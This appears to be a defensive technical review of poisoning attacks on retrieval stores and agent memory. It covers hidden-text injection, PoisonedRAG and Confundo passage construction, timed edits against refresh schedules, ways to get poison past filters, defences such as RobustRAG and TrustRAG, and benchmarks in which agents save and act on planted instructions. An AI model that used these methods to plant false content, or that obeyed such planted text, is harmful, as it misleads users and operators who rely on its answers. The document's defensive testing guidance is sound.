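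| Where the instruction was | No cleaning (%) | Sanitised (%) | Normalised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text hidden by styling | 34.0 | 12.3 | 33.1 |
| Text positioned off the screen | 30.1 | 9.8 | 29.3 |
| Alt text | 27.8 | 11.1 | 27.0 |
| Labels for screen readers | 9.6 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Text with zero-width characters | 23.2 | 23.0 | 7.8 |

An operator needs both sanitising and normalising, since each stops attacks that the other doesn't. Sanitising added only 3.1% to the system's response time, and normalising added less than 0.5%. Neither removes visible text, though. When Guo and Wei turned on all their defences, 49% of the attacks that still worked were plain commands in the body of the page.

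Other file types have the same weakness. Castagnaro, Salviati and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Threat in Plain Text*, tested 19 ways of hiding or disguising text in Word, HTML and PDF files on five popular document loaders, the programs that read files into a store. The attacks succeeded in 74.4% of 357 scenarios. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) describes a variant in which a doctored font makes the letters on the screen differ from the characters an extractor reads.

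Extraction can also mislead by leaving text out. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a manual whose pressure limit is outside the main body, such as in the footer. An extractor that reads only the body drops the limit, and the model then summarises the manual without it. The stored text contains no false claims, so checking for them would not reveal the omission.

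In *Confundo*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose that site owners hide false text in their pages to stop others from using their content in RAG systems without permission. They built a homepage for a fictitious academic and added false statements that browsers do not display. A RAG system built on the original page could answer 40 questions about the person, but one built on the protected page could answer only two of them. An operator who scrapes such a site would get false entries even though the owner did not set out to attack anyone's agent.

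Operators can test their extractor by publishing a page with a different harmless phrase in each hiding place, running it through the pipeline and searching the index for the phrases.

### PoisonedRAG and its two conditions

Getting a passage into the index does not guarantee that a model will ever read it, because a store may hold millions of passages and a search returns only a few. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) was an early and influential study of this problem. The attacker picks a target question Q and a false target answer R, then writes a passage P that has to meet two conditions:

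- **Retrieval condition.** P must be among the k passages that the system retrieves for Q.
- **Generation condition.** The model must answer R when it reads Q with P as its only context.

These conditions can conflict. A passage that merely repeats the question will rank very high but contains no answer, while a plain false statement may rank too low to reach the model. Zou and colleagues solved this by joining two pieces of text, P = S ⊕ I, where S gets the passage retrieved and I carries the false claim.

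For I, the researchers had a language model write a statement of about 30 words, then checked whether a model reading it gave the false answer. If it did not, they tried again, needing fewer than three attempts on average. For S, they used the target question itself, since no text resembles a question more closely. This version needs no access to the victim's encoder. In a second version, the attacker has a copy of the encoder and adjusts S to raise the similarity score further.

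Zou and colleagues tested 100 questions on each of three public datasets, whose stores held between 2.7 million and 8.8 million passages. They added five poisoned texts per question, and the system retrieved five passages for each answer. The main success rate they reported was 90%. With Google's PaLM 2 as the answering model and no access to the encoder, the attack succeeded 97% of the time on Natural Questions, 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS MARCO. It worked about as well on a larger store built from Wikipedia the way Lewis and colleagues built theirs.

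The researchers also tested each half of the passage separately. On Natural Questions, S alone almost always reached the model but produced the false answer just 3% of the time. The false statement alone produced it only 69% of the time, because the system often failed to retrieve the statement. On HotpotQA, the false statement alone was enough, so an ordinary false web page may need no special preparation if it closely matches a question.

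The size of the store gave little protection, because the five poisoned texts, about 0.0002% of the 2.7 million in the store, competed only with the few passages closest to the question. On Natural Questions, an average of 4.8 of the five retrieved passages were poisoned. Removing exact duplicates did not help either, because the language model that wrote the poisoned texts had worded each one differently.

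### One, three or five poisoned passages

Suppose an employee asks why the VPN client keeps disconnecting, and the system retrieves five passages. If one comes from the attacker's page and names a fake repair tool, 20% of the context is poisoned, and the model still receives four genuine passages. With three poisoned passages the share rises to 60%, and with five the context contains no genuine text.

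Zou and colleagues varied how many of the five passages were poisoned and measured the result each time. The figures below are for the version without access to the encoder.

| Poisoned passages in the top 5 | Share of the context | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 3 | 60% | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |

These are use rates, because they cover only cases where the system has already retrieved the poison. A single poisoned passage among the five succeeded about half the time, so the model does not simply side with the majority. A likely reason is that many genuine passages are on the right subject but do not answer the question. Even without an attack, the system answered only 70% of the Natural Questions items correctly. A poisoned passage states its answer directly, and it may be the only one of the five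 that does.

Retrieving more passages can reduce the poisoned share of the context. If the store contains five poisoned texts on a question and the system retrieves 20 passages, at most a quarter of the context is poisoned. Zou and colleagues found that the attack's success rate fell once the number of retrieved passages exceeded the number of poisoned texts. An attacker can respond by adding more poisoned texts, and a single long page, like the one with the TIME advertisement, can supply many. Counting passages can therefore make one website look like several sources that agree.

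A poisoned text can also affect questions the attacker did not choose. Zou and colleagues found that the retriever returned a false text about the number of Death Stars in Star Wars for a question about how many seasons a Star Wars series has. In a store of support documents, a false passage about disconnections could also come up for questions about slow connections or failed logins.

### Whether the early success rates carry over

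The 97% success rate was measured under favourable conditions. Zou and colleagues put the poisoned texts straight into the store, so they did not measure how often a crawler would collect them. They also knew the exact wording of each question. In the same study, the rate fell in more complex systems. It was 73% to 87% in two RAG designs that check the quality of retrieved text. Against an agent that chose its own searches, it was 72% on Natural Questions, 58% on HotpotQA and 52% on MS MARCO.

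The amount of correct information in the store makes a larger difference. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) compared attacks on the usual datasets with attacks on versions that had more texts giving the correct answer. On Natural Questions, the extra texts cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 62% to 11%.

They also tested CorruptRAG, a 2025 attack that needs only one poisoned text per question. Its designers thought it unrealistic to assume that an attacker can outnumber the correct passages, so they designed the text to work even when most passages are correct. With more correct texts in the store, the share of answers that one version changed fell from 88% to 50%.

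These results suggest that risk varies greatly within a single store. The agent's answer is hard to corrupt when the manual, the release notes and several forum threads all answer the question correctly. But if the question is about an obscure error code or a fault that appeared last week, the store may have no correct passage to compete with the false one. Employees are also more likely to need the agent's help with such a question, because they can't easily find the answer elsewhere.

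#### Splitting and rephrasing

Hu, Jiang and colleagues argue that earlier studies also overestimated how well their attacks work because real systems split documents into chunks, which can cut a poisoned text in two, and because real users don't phrase a question exactly as the attacker expected.

Longer attack texts are more likely to be split between chunks. Hu, Jiang and colleagues used chunks of 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. The texts of AuthChain, an earlier attack, averaged 115 words, so most would not fit into one chunk. A 40-token text at a random position would cross a chunk boundary about 30% of the time (39 of the 128 possible starting points).

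Operators often let neighbouring chunks overlap so that no sentence loses its context, but the overlap also keeps short poisoned passages intact. In Guo and Wei's experiments, each chunk shared 128 tokens with the next, so any text of up to 128 tokens appeared complete in at least one chunk.

Rewording the target questions had a separate and larger effect. In tests by Hu, Jiang and colleagues, it cut the success of earlier attacks by a further 40–50%. Zou and colleagues had found a much smaller drop, from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 79% on MS MARCO. The number of poisoned texts probably explains part of the difference. Zou and colleagues planted five per question, so a reworded question that failed to retrieve one could still retrieve the others. Hu, Jiang and colleagues' standard test used a single text inside a longer document.

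The team then built Confundo, an attack designed to survive both effects. They trained a small language model to write poison, rewarding texts that resembled the question according to three different encoders, led another model to the false answer, worked for several rewordings of the question, and read fluently. They also cut each text at a random point and scored the better half, so the model learned to write texts that still worked after a split.

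Confundo succeeded on 88% of questions about the Harry Potter books with one text per question, against 54% for AuthChain, the best of the earlier attacks. Rewording the questions reduced its success by only 7%. Without the training for splitting and rewording, its success dropped to about 60%. The team did not need to know which model the victim used, and success stayed between 86% and 92% across answering models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

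The early percentages are therefore poor predictors for a particular system, but the threat is real. Ordinary processing weakens poisoned text written without that processing in mind, but an attacker who plans for it can recover most of the lost effect. The same is true of reranking, which reorders retrieved passages by relevance before the model reads them. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* reports that reranking makes earlier attacks much less effective, then presents a stronger attack. Confundo still succeeded 78% of the time with a reranker in place.

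All of these experiments start with the poison already in the documents the system indexes, so none measures how likely a page on the open web is to corrupt a given store. An operator can at least measure what happens once poison is in the store by adding harmless false passages to a copy and asking it questions from past support tickets, in the employees' own words. The test should include topics on which the store holds only one or two good passages.

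### How long poison lasts in a store

Suppose the indexing program fetches a VPN guide on 1 March and receives a poisoned version. On 10 March the attacker restores the original. On 20 March the agent gives an employee bad advice from its stored copy, and a colleague opens the source address to check it. The colleague sees a sound guide and assumes the model made a mistake. If the site uses cloaking, the attacker doesn't have to restore the original, because the site already shows it to people using a browser.

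The next refresh, on 1 April, will remove the poisoned passages if the attacker has really taken them off the page and the new copy replaces the old one. If the program adds new copies without deleting old ones, the poisoned passages stay. They can also stay if the page has disappeared and the program skips addresses that return an error. If the site is still cloaking, the program collects the poison again, now with a more recent date. An operator who deletes a poisoned passage but leaves its address on the list may find it back in the store after the next refresh.

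#### Split-view poisoning

Researchers had already found that AI training data has the same gap between what a reviewer sees and what a system downloads. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied datasets that consist of image addresses and captions. The maintainer collects the list, and users download the images later. In between, some of the domain names expire, and anyone who buys one can serve different images to everyone who then downloads the dataset. Carlini and colleagues called this split-view poisoning.

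Researchers checked ten image datasets in 2022 and found that an attacker could have spent $1,000 on expired domains and controlled at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images in each. For two of them, LAION-400M and COYO-700M, $60 would have been enough to poison 0.01% of the images, a share that earlier research had found sufficient for some attacks. Older datasets were more exposed because more of their domains had expired. The researchers knew of no real attack of this kind.

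In split-view poisoning, the reviewer and the system receive different content because they visit at different times, while cloaking can show them different content at the same moment. A retrieval store is vulnerable to both. Its list of approved sites goes out of date just as a dataset's does, and a technology blog that staff approved two years ago may have a new owner. The attacker also needs far less material than for poisoning training data. One false passage can change an answer as soon as the store indexes it, whereas poisoned training data has no effect until someone trains a model on it.

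#### Timing a refresh

Carlini and colleagues also described an attack, which they called frontrunning, on pages that the attacker can change only briefly. Volunteers revert vandalism on Wikipedia within minutes on average, but anyone who copies the site during those minutes keeps the false version. Articles were copied into Wikipedia's official snapshots in a predictable order, so an attacker could edit an article just before it was copied. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents.

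A simple calculation shows why predictability matters. Suppose a page carries poison for d days and the store refreshes every T days, where d is less than T. If the refresh happens at a random time relative to the edit, it catches the poison with probability d/T, and the poisoned copy then stays for T days. The expected exposure is

(d/T) × T = d

If a retrieval store refreshes its copy of a page every 30 days, a malicious edit that is live for one day at a random time has a 1 in 30 chance of being copied. A copied edit stays in the store for 30 days, so the average exposure is one day. An attacker who knows the schedule can be sure of the full 30 days with an edit that lasts an hour. More frequent refreshes limit the damage from a well-timed edit but do not change the average exposure from a randomly timed one.

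Carlini and colleagues recommend taking snapshots in random order, or holding new content back and applying any corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. Both measures suit Wikipedia and moderated forums but do little against a site the attacker owns, where the poison can stay up indefinitely and no moderator will remove it.

#### What a hash can check

Carlini and colleagues recommend cryptographic hashes as a defense against split-view poisoning. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and practically any change to the file produces a different code. If the maintainer publishes a hash for each image, users can discard any image that no longer matches its hash. Six of the ten datasets adopted the check. Its main drawback is that it also rejects images with harmless changes, such as resizing or cropping.

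This drawback is worse for web pages, whose headlines and adverts can change between two visits. A hash also proves only that two copies are identical, so if the indexing program computes it from a cloaked page, it will match the poisoned text at every later check.

Hashes are more useful when a person has reviewed the stored text. The operator can then let unchanged passages through at the next refresh and hold changed ones for another review. The reviewer has to read the copy in the store, because the live page may be different. It also helps to save the site's original response, with the date and the name the fetcher used, since the site may never send that version to a person.

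## Testing defences that filter retrieved passages

If a poisoned passage gets into a store, the operator can still try to stop it after the search returns passages and before the model answers. Researchers have built defences that answer from each passage separately, check passages against each other, remove passages that are too alike, or score how predictable the text is. Each defence relies on an assumption that an attacker can break, most easily when the question is obscure and the store holds little genuine text about it.

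### Answering from each passage separately

An ordinary RAG system gives the model all the retrieved passages at once, so one hostile passage can change how the model uses the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposed RobustRAG to prevent this. If the search returns ten passages, RobustRAG asks the model the question ten times, with one passage each time, and tells it to reply "I don't know" if the passage doesn't help. It then counts how many answers contain each keyword and discards the rare keywords. Finally, the model answers the question from the remaining keywords, without the passages.

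The version for short answers keeps a keyword if at least a fifth of the answers contain it. If eight of ten passages about a VPN fault produce an answer, a keyword must appear in at least two of those answers, so a fake repair tool named in only one poisoned passage is removed. If only four passages produce an answer, one appearance is enough, and the fake tool stays on the list with the genuine fix.

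Because each passage has limited influence, Xiang and colleagues could calculate a minimum accuracy that holds whatever the attacker writes. For multiple-choice questions, the system takes a vote. If nine genuine passages give six votes to one option and three to another, a single poisoned passage cannot change the winner. With one poisoned passage among ten, they could guarantee correct answers to 71% of multiple-choice questions and 38% of short-answer questions about recent news. RobustRAG cut the success rate of actual attacks from over 90% to about 10%.

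RobustRAG relies on useful genuine passages outnumbering poisoned ones. When five of the ten passages were poisoned, the guaranteed accuracy fell to zero. Xiang and colleagues point out that even a person could not answer reliably from such a set alone. RobustRAG also has trouble with questions that require facts from several passages, for example when a setting is named in the manual but the versions that need it are listed in a release note. It took between 1.2 and 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG.

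### Checking passages against each other

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also has the model answer from each passage separately, but then uses a smaller model to check whether each pair of answers contradicts each other. It keeps the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict each other. If two sets are equally large, it keeps the one with higher-ranked passages.

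Shen and colleagues tested the defence by putting a planted instruction in the top-ranked of ten passages. The attack cut GPT-4o mini's accuracy on Natural Questions from 67% to 31% without the defence, and from 66% to 60% with it. Their mathematical guarantee holds only if the attacker controls at most a fifth of the passages and the smaller model rarely misjudges a contradiction.

Genuine passages can also disagree. Three support articles may contradict each other because each describes a fix for a different version of the VPN client. Two poisoned passages that recommend the same fake tool would then form the largest compatible set. An attacker can also avoid contradiction by adding a harmful step to the correct instructions.

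The preference for higher-ranked passages suits web search, where search engine companies have spent decades learning to demote spam. In a company's own store, rank usually reflects only a passage's similarity to the question, so an attacker can raise a passage's rank by wording it like the question.

Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, tested their own version of the contradiction check on sets of passages that were about half poisoned. The check removed 46% of the genuine passages and only 6.5% of the poisoned ones. Shen and colleagues' guarantee covers only sets with far less poison, but PoisonedRAG's usual five texts per question can easily produce sets like these.

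*RADAR* (2026) adds the system's previous answer to the comparison and adjusts that answer's influence as new evidence arrives. This could keep a correct answer stable during an attack, but it could also protect poisoned text if the previous answer was based on it.

### Removing passages that are too alike

Attackers who write several passages for one question often produce texts with similar embeddings. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses this similarity in the first stage of its defence. It sorts the retrieved passages into two groups by their embeddings and removes a group whose members are suspiciously alike. It also measures how many words the passages share, to avoid discarding genuine passages grouped with a single poisoned one. *SeCon-RAG* (2025) uses a similar filter, assuming that poisoned texts for the same question share phrasing or a template.

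A single poisoned passage has no near-copies, so TrustRAG's first stage is designed to leave it for the second. In the second stage, the model generates information about the question from its training alone, compares this with the retrieved passages, discards conflicting or irrelevant material, and answers from whichever source seems more reliable. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B gave the attacker's answer on Natural Questions.

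| Share of passages poisoned | No defence (%) | RobustRAG (%) | TrustRAG, first stage only (%) | TrustRAG, both stages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 73 | 27 | 50 | 9 |
| 60% | 97 | 63 | 3 | 1 |
| 100% | 98 | 83 | 6 | 2 |

TrustRAG still answered 83% of questions correctly when every retrieved passage was poisoned. Since the passages contained nothing genuine, the correct answers must have come from what the model learned in training. Llama 3.1 8B could answer 70% of the questions without retrieving anything. A model's training would not cover a fault that appeared in a company's VPN client last week, so TrustRAG may protect much less well on the questions for which a company most needs a retrieval store.

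### Scoring how predictable the text is

Some attacks add odd strings of characters to a passage to make the search retrieve it. A language model can detect these because it assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it. Perplexity summarises these probabilities for a text of N tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token. If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Less predictable text has a higher perplexity, and a perplexity filter removes passages that score above a cut-off.

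A perplexity filter relies on poison reading less naturally than genuine text. Attackers can evade it by having a language model write fluent false statements, as PoisonedRAG does. Zhou and colleagues found that the scores of poisoned and genuine passages overlapped considerably. In Kumar and Sahaym's tests, a perplexity filter missed all of PoisonedRAG's original passages but only 6% of the medical poison that the researchers had generated from a template, so a filter that catches one set of poison may miss another.

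### Ranking poison is not the same as catching it

Many filters give each passage a suspicion score and remove passages that score above a cut-off. Researchers often summarise such a filter's performance with its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned passage scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

A filter can rate every poisoned passage as more suspicious than every genuine one and still block nothing. Suppose genuine passages score between 0.01 and 0.10, poisoned ones score between 0.20 and 0.40, and the operator has set the cut-off at 0.50. The AUROC is 1, but every poisoned passage gets through.

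In an October 2026 study, Kumar and Sahaym measured how often this gap appears. They built four stores of general, medical, financial and legal text, each with roughly 21,000 to 34,000 passages, and ran ten defences on the same retrieved passages. They then edited the poison to remove features unrelated to its false claims, and measured both the ranking and the decisions at each filter's own cut-off.

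One such feature was the target question at the start of every PoisonedRAG passage. When the researchers deleted it, the search still retrieved 93% of the passages. Much of the measured performance of RAGuard, a filter that examines predictability and similarity to the question, had come from detecting this repeated question. Without it, RAGuard's AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.758, and the share of poisoned passages it missed rose from 19% to 76%.

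The medical poison could also be recognised by its length, because it was much shorter than the genuine medical passages. The researchers therefore padded it to a normal length with meaningless shuffled words. After padding, a filter they had trained still ranked the passages well, with an AUROC of 0.953, but it missed 98.6% of the poison at its normal cut-off. A new cut-off that removed 5% of genuine passages reduced the misses to 32%. The padding also raised the share of poison that TrustRAG's first stage missed from zero to 83%.

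Changing a filter's cut-off cannot help if its scores do not separate poisoned passages from clean ones. When Kumar and Sahaym removed the question from the medical poison and eliminated the difference in length between poisoned and clean passages, their filter's AUROC fell to 0.503, about the same as guessing.

TrustRAG's first stage did not depend on the repeated question in the same way. The researchers ran its released code on PoisonedRAG's original passages, with all five poisoned passages among the ten candidates. The code removed 99.6% of the poisoned passages when they included the question and 98.0% when they did not. However, the code normally receives only the top five results, and these were usually all poisoned. In that setting, it removed every passage for 84 of the 100 questions, so the model had to answer without any retrieved text.

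The researchers also reviewed 21 published evaluations of defences. At least eight used poison that contained the target question, and another five used poison recognisable by its length or repetition. Twelve did not report how many genuine passages the defence removed at the cut-off it used. High detection rates in these studies may therefore reflect how the poison was built.

The study is limited because it used only 40 test questions per store, made most of its poison from templates, and tested the researchers' own reconstructions of several filters. The experiment that deleted the question from PoisonedRAG's passages avoids the template problem, because those passages came from the original attack.

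### Wrong answers that a defence introduces

A defence can change good answers as well as bad ones. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, also published in October, tested for this by recording four answers to each question:

| | Defence off | Defence on |
|---|---|---|
| Clean passages | Normal answer | Effect of the defence without an attack |
| Poisoned passages | Effect of the attack | Effect of the defence during an attack |

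They kept the question, the attacker's target answer and the answering model the same throughout, so they could count the attacks that a defence prevented and subtract those that succeeded only with the defence on. They used 100 questions from each of HotpotQA and Natural Questions, and adapted RobustRAG and TrustRAG to run on the same passages.

With one poisoned passage per question on HotpotQA, 60 of the 100 answers generated without a defence contained the attacker's target. TrustRAG removed the target from 20 answers but added it to 20 others, so the total stayed at 60. RobustRAG removed it from 15 and added it to 15 others, which also left the total at 60. Counting only the prevented attacks would make both defences look effective.

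Some of these answers mentioned the target only to reject it. Dahal and Xiong read the 40 TrustRAG answers that had changed and confirmed that the defence had prevented the attack in 16 cases and newly allowed it to succeed in only 6. They then had a language model judge whether each answer endorsed the attacker's claim. The table gives the results for the same 100 HotpotQA questions.

| Defence | Contains the attacker's answer | Endorses it, according to the judge |
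|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 35 |
| RobustRAG | 60 | 34 |
| Warning about unreliable evidence | 72 | 61 |
| TrustRAG | 60 | 11 |

TrustRAG reduced successful attacks, although simple text matching had hidden the benefit. RobustRAG made almost no difference on HotpotQA, probably because the questions require facts from more than one passage. On Natural Questions, where one passage is often enough, it reduced endorsements from 42 to 20. Warning the model about unreliable evidence worsened results on both datasets, so operators should test even simple instructions before relying on them.

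The judge was uncertain about 9 of the undefended answers and 10 of TrustRAG's, so the exact size of the improvement is unclear. How much TrustRAG harms normal use is even less clear, because the judge could not decide whether 147 of its answers to 200 HotpotQA questions without poison were correct.

Dahal and Xiong also tested detectors that make the system refuse when the retrieved passages look suspicious as a group. One, which checked for an unusual gap between the passages' retrieval scores, caught 59 of 60 successful attacks that used one poisoned passage per question, but none of the 96 that used five. Five poisoned passages filled the whole retrieved set, so there were no genuine ones for them to stand out from. An attacker could fill the set in the same way by publishing several pages about a fault that nobody else has described.

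### How refusals can hide behind a low attack success rate

The attack success rate is usually the share of poisoned questions for which the system gives the attacker's answer. A refusal counts as a failed attack, so a system that refused every question would have the best possible rate, 0%.

Suppose an operator tests 100 poisoned questions. Without a defence, the system gives 60 wrong answers, all chosen by the attacker, and 40 correct ones. With the defence, it gives 5 wrong answers and refuses 70 questions, which leaves 25 correct answers.

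| | Wrong | Refused | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the defence | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| With the defence | 5 | 70 | 25 |

The attack success rate falls from 60% to 5%, but the system also gives 15 fewer correct answers. It gets 5 of the 30 questions it does answer wrong, so someone who receives an answer has about a 17% chance of receiving a wrong one, much higher than the 5% attack success rate.

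The operator may still accept 70 refusals if a wrong answer would send an employee's password to an attacker and a refusal would only send the employee to the helpdesk. But the operator also needs to know how many questions the system refuses when nobody is attacking it, because most questions won't involve poisoned passages.

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) tested defences at several stages of a system for UK building regulations, using 150 questions. One defence withheld an answer if a model could not confirm it from the cited evidence. Every configuration with this check refused 69–80% of the poisoned questions, and accuracy on clean data fell by as much as 74 percentage points. In the main tests, the check never identified a contradiction, only answers it could not confirm.

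He also tested a filter based on provenance, the record of where a passage came from. It admitted text only from documents on an approved list. This caused no measurable loss of clean accuracy in the main configuration, but accuracy fell by 32 points in another version. The filter does not check whether a document is true, so it cannot stop poison on an approved page. Text from unlisted documents could also still reach the model through summaries that carried no record of their source.

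### Figures that an honest test must report

An operator who plants harmless false passages in a copy of the store can test a defence in the same way. The number of planted passages should vary, because a defence that stops one may fail against five. The report should give these figures:

1. Accuracy on clean data, with and without the defence. This is the share of all questions that the system answers correctly, with refusals counted as not correct.
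2. Accuracy under attack, on the same questions, beside the share of answers that endorse the attacker's claim. People should check a sample of these answers, because text matching can mistake a rejection for an endorsement.
3. Refusals, separately for clean and poisoned questions.
4. False alarms at the chosen cut-off, meaning the share of genuine passages that the filter removes, together with the share of poison it misses. A 5% false-alarm rate can be costly. If false alarms are independent, a filter with this rate will remove at least one of ten genuine passages for about 40% of questions (1 − 0.95¹⁰).
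5. Results against an attacker who knows the defence and can adjust the poison to get past it. In Kumar and Sahaym's test, an attacker who could check up to 500 times per passage whether the filter admitted it got 97.7% of poisoned passages past the researchers' own filter. The tester should also confirm that the search still retrieves the adjusted passages and that they still carry the false claim.

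## How reading a web page can create a false memory

Filters on retrieved passages protect a store that staff have filled with pages they chose. When an agent fills its own memory, an attacker can get content into it if the agent opens the attacker's page and the memory writer saves something from it. The page doesn't have to be on the operator's list of addresses.

### The two kinds of memory writer

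When the agent saves memories itself with a tool, the attacker's text can directly cause it to save one. While working on the VPN ticket, the support agent might mistake a sentence on the attacker's page for a request to save something, or judge the sentence worth keeping. It then passes a short text to the memory tool, which stores it.

When a separate program extracts the memories afterwards, how the attacker's claim reaches memory depends on what that program receives. If it receives the full session record, including tool outputs, it reads the attacker's text directly. In the version that Pulipaka and colleagues tested, it received only the user's question and the agent's answer, so the claim had to appear in the answer first. For example, the support agent might mention in its reply that the company uses a certain repair tool. The program would then save this as a fact about the company,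 with nothing to show that it came from a web page.

The attack is harder because the claim must appear in the assistant's answer before it can be stored, but the extraction program may not be selective about what it stores. The team adapted the program's prompt from Mem0's, which has instructions to cover everything the user and the assistant say.

In both designs, models rarely store a planted memory word for word. They shorten and rephrase it, often into a statement about the user, so searching the memory for the page's exact wording may find nothing.

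### Four routes into memory

Dash and colleagues describe four write channels, which differ in what starts the write and what determines the stored text.

| Channel | What starts the write | What determines the stored text |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | Text that tells the agent to remember something | The instruction itself |
| Standing policy | Content that seems to fit a rule in the system prompt, such as "save relevant information" | The model's judgement of what fits the rule |
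| Compaction | The context fills up or the session ends | The model's summary of the session |
| New procedure | The agent completes a new kind of task or recovers from an error | The steps that the agent took |

Only the first channel requires a command on the page. A false VPN guide could enter memory through the second channel because it looks relevant, or through the third because several pages repeat the same claim and the model treats repetition as a sign of importance. If the agent follows the guide and the ticket closes, it can save the attacker's steps as a standard procedure through the fourth channel.

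The researchers trace these routes to nine weaknesses. Two are in the model, which cannot reliably tell instructions from data or track where a statement came from. Two are in the prompts, where the rules on what to save are vague and the compaction instructions do not distinguish trusted from untrusted sources.

The other five are in the system's design. Text from every source shares one context, and nothing checks an entry between the decision to save it and its storage. An attacker can trigger compaction by making a page long enough to fill the context. Agents that write their own procedures do so without inspection, and some later refine them, treating each error-free run as confirmation. A poisoned step can then become harder to remove because the agent has built later steps around it.

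### Agents that save more are easier to poison

To measure these risks, Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a set of 3,240 attack cases released in June 2026. In each case, an agent carries out an ordinary task, such as handling email or reading a file, and the material it reads contains one instruction planted by an attacker. A language model then checks whether the agent's memory contains that instruction. If it does, the researchers start a new session with a related question and check whether the stored instruction changes what the agent does.

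The cases ran on OpenClaw and Hermes, both with default settings and the same model, GPT-OSS-120B. In the table, "written" is the write rate. "Followed" is the share of written entries that the agent both retrieved and used in the later session, changing its behaviour.

| Attack | OpenClaw: written (%) | OpenClaw: followed (%) | Hermes: written (%) | Hermes: followed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command to remember | 18 | 44 | 43 | 86 |
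| Command that waits for the user to agree to something | 68 | 14 | 76 | 93 |
| Claim repeated until compaction | 45 | 11 | 85 | 70 |
| Plausible false fact | 8 | 6 | 65 | 42 |
| False record of a past success | 32 | 12 | 73 | 35 |
| Harmful step in a new procedure | – | – | 58 | 62 |
| Average | 34 | 17 | 67 | 65 |

OpenClaw does not write procedures in this way, so the sixth attack did not apply to it. Hermes was easier to poison than OpenClaw with each of the other five. Its rules on what to save are more permissive, it compacts its memory at only 2,200 characters, and it loads its memory automatically, whereas OpenClaw has to search its own. Dash and colleagues conclude that the features that help an agent learn from long tasks also expose it to poisoning.

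The two agents differ in many ways, and the researchers did not change one feature at a time, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap comes from saving more and how much from loading memory automatically. Automatic loading probably explains much of the difference in the "followed" columns, because the agent doesn't have to search for an entry that is already in its context.

Write rates differed most, in relative terms, for the plausible false fact, which OpenClaw saved in 8% of cases and Hermes in 65%. It is also hard to filter. The best of the four prompt injection defences tested flagged 84% of the attacks with recognisable command or repetition patterns but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary content.

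MPBench does not fully reproduce web browsing. For web pages, email and Slack messages, the researchers labelled the hostile text as untrusted external data and gave it to the agent alongside the user's question. A page that an agent fetches itself may not have such a label.

### How often six models saved a false memory

Pulipaka and colleagues ran a larger comparison of models in May 2026. They built 700 pairs, each with a document and a false memory the attacker wanted saved. Of these, 500 had behaviour goals, such as planting a false preference, belief or personal fact. The other 200 had action goals, which would affect what an agent does with its tools, such as where it uploads backups.

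The documents came from 15 sources, including court cases, company filings, code and news, and 72 of them were web pages. A user attached one of the documents and asked an ordinary question about it. The payload was at the end of the document, worded like a note the user had added. A write counted as successful only if a judging model found that the saved memory had the meaning the attacker intended.

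The table shows write rates without any added defence.

| Model | Memory tool: behaviour goals (%) | Memory tool: action goals (%) | Separate program: behaviour goals (%) | Separate program: action goals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 97.0 | 80.4 | 61.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 91.5 | 75.0 | 46.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 6.5 | 13.6 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 67.0 | 54.2 | 59.0 |
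| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 81.0 | 78.8 | 65.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2 | 88.5 | 86.4 | 82.5 |

The paper's appendix gives 82.2% instead of 96.2% for DeepSeek's behaviour goals with the memory tool, so that figure is uncertain.

With the memory tool, GPT-5.5 saved almost every false memory about the user, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved about two thirds of them. On action goals, GPT-5.5 saved 91.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 6.5%. Safety training may make models less likely to save instructions to send data or run programs than an apparent preference for a brand. The payload may also explain part of the drop on action goals, because the researchers developed it only on behaviour goals.

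Write rates were lower with the separate program because the answering model had to repeat the false claim and the program then had to save it. When the team passed the same 420 conversations through five models in the program's role, the write rate ranged from 24% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 64% with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The main test used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, so an operator with a stricter program could see much lower rates than those in the table.

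#### What changed the write rate and what did not

The payload mattered as much as the model. The researchers also tried an older attack that hides the false memory in a fake customer review. With the memory tool, GPT-5.5 saved 4% of this attack's behaviour goals, Sonnet saved none, and DeepSeek saved 79%. An operator who tested GPT-5.5 only with the fake review would have judged it nearly immune, even though the newer form of the attack almost always works on it.

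In a separate test of 20 wordings on three models, open requests to save something succeeded 96% of the time on Kimi K2.6 and 98% on GPT-5.4. Brief notes and indirect hints succeeded less than 10% of the time on both. Among payloads that try to trigger the memory tool, the most effective were therefore also among the easiest to recognise. But an agent that saves freely may keep a plausible false fact, of the kind in MPBench, without being asked.

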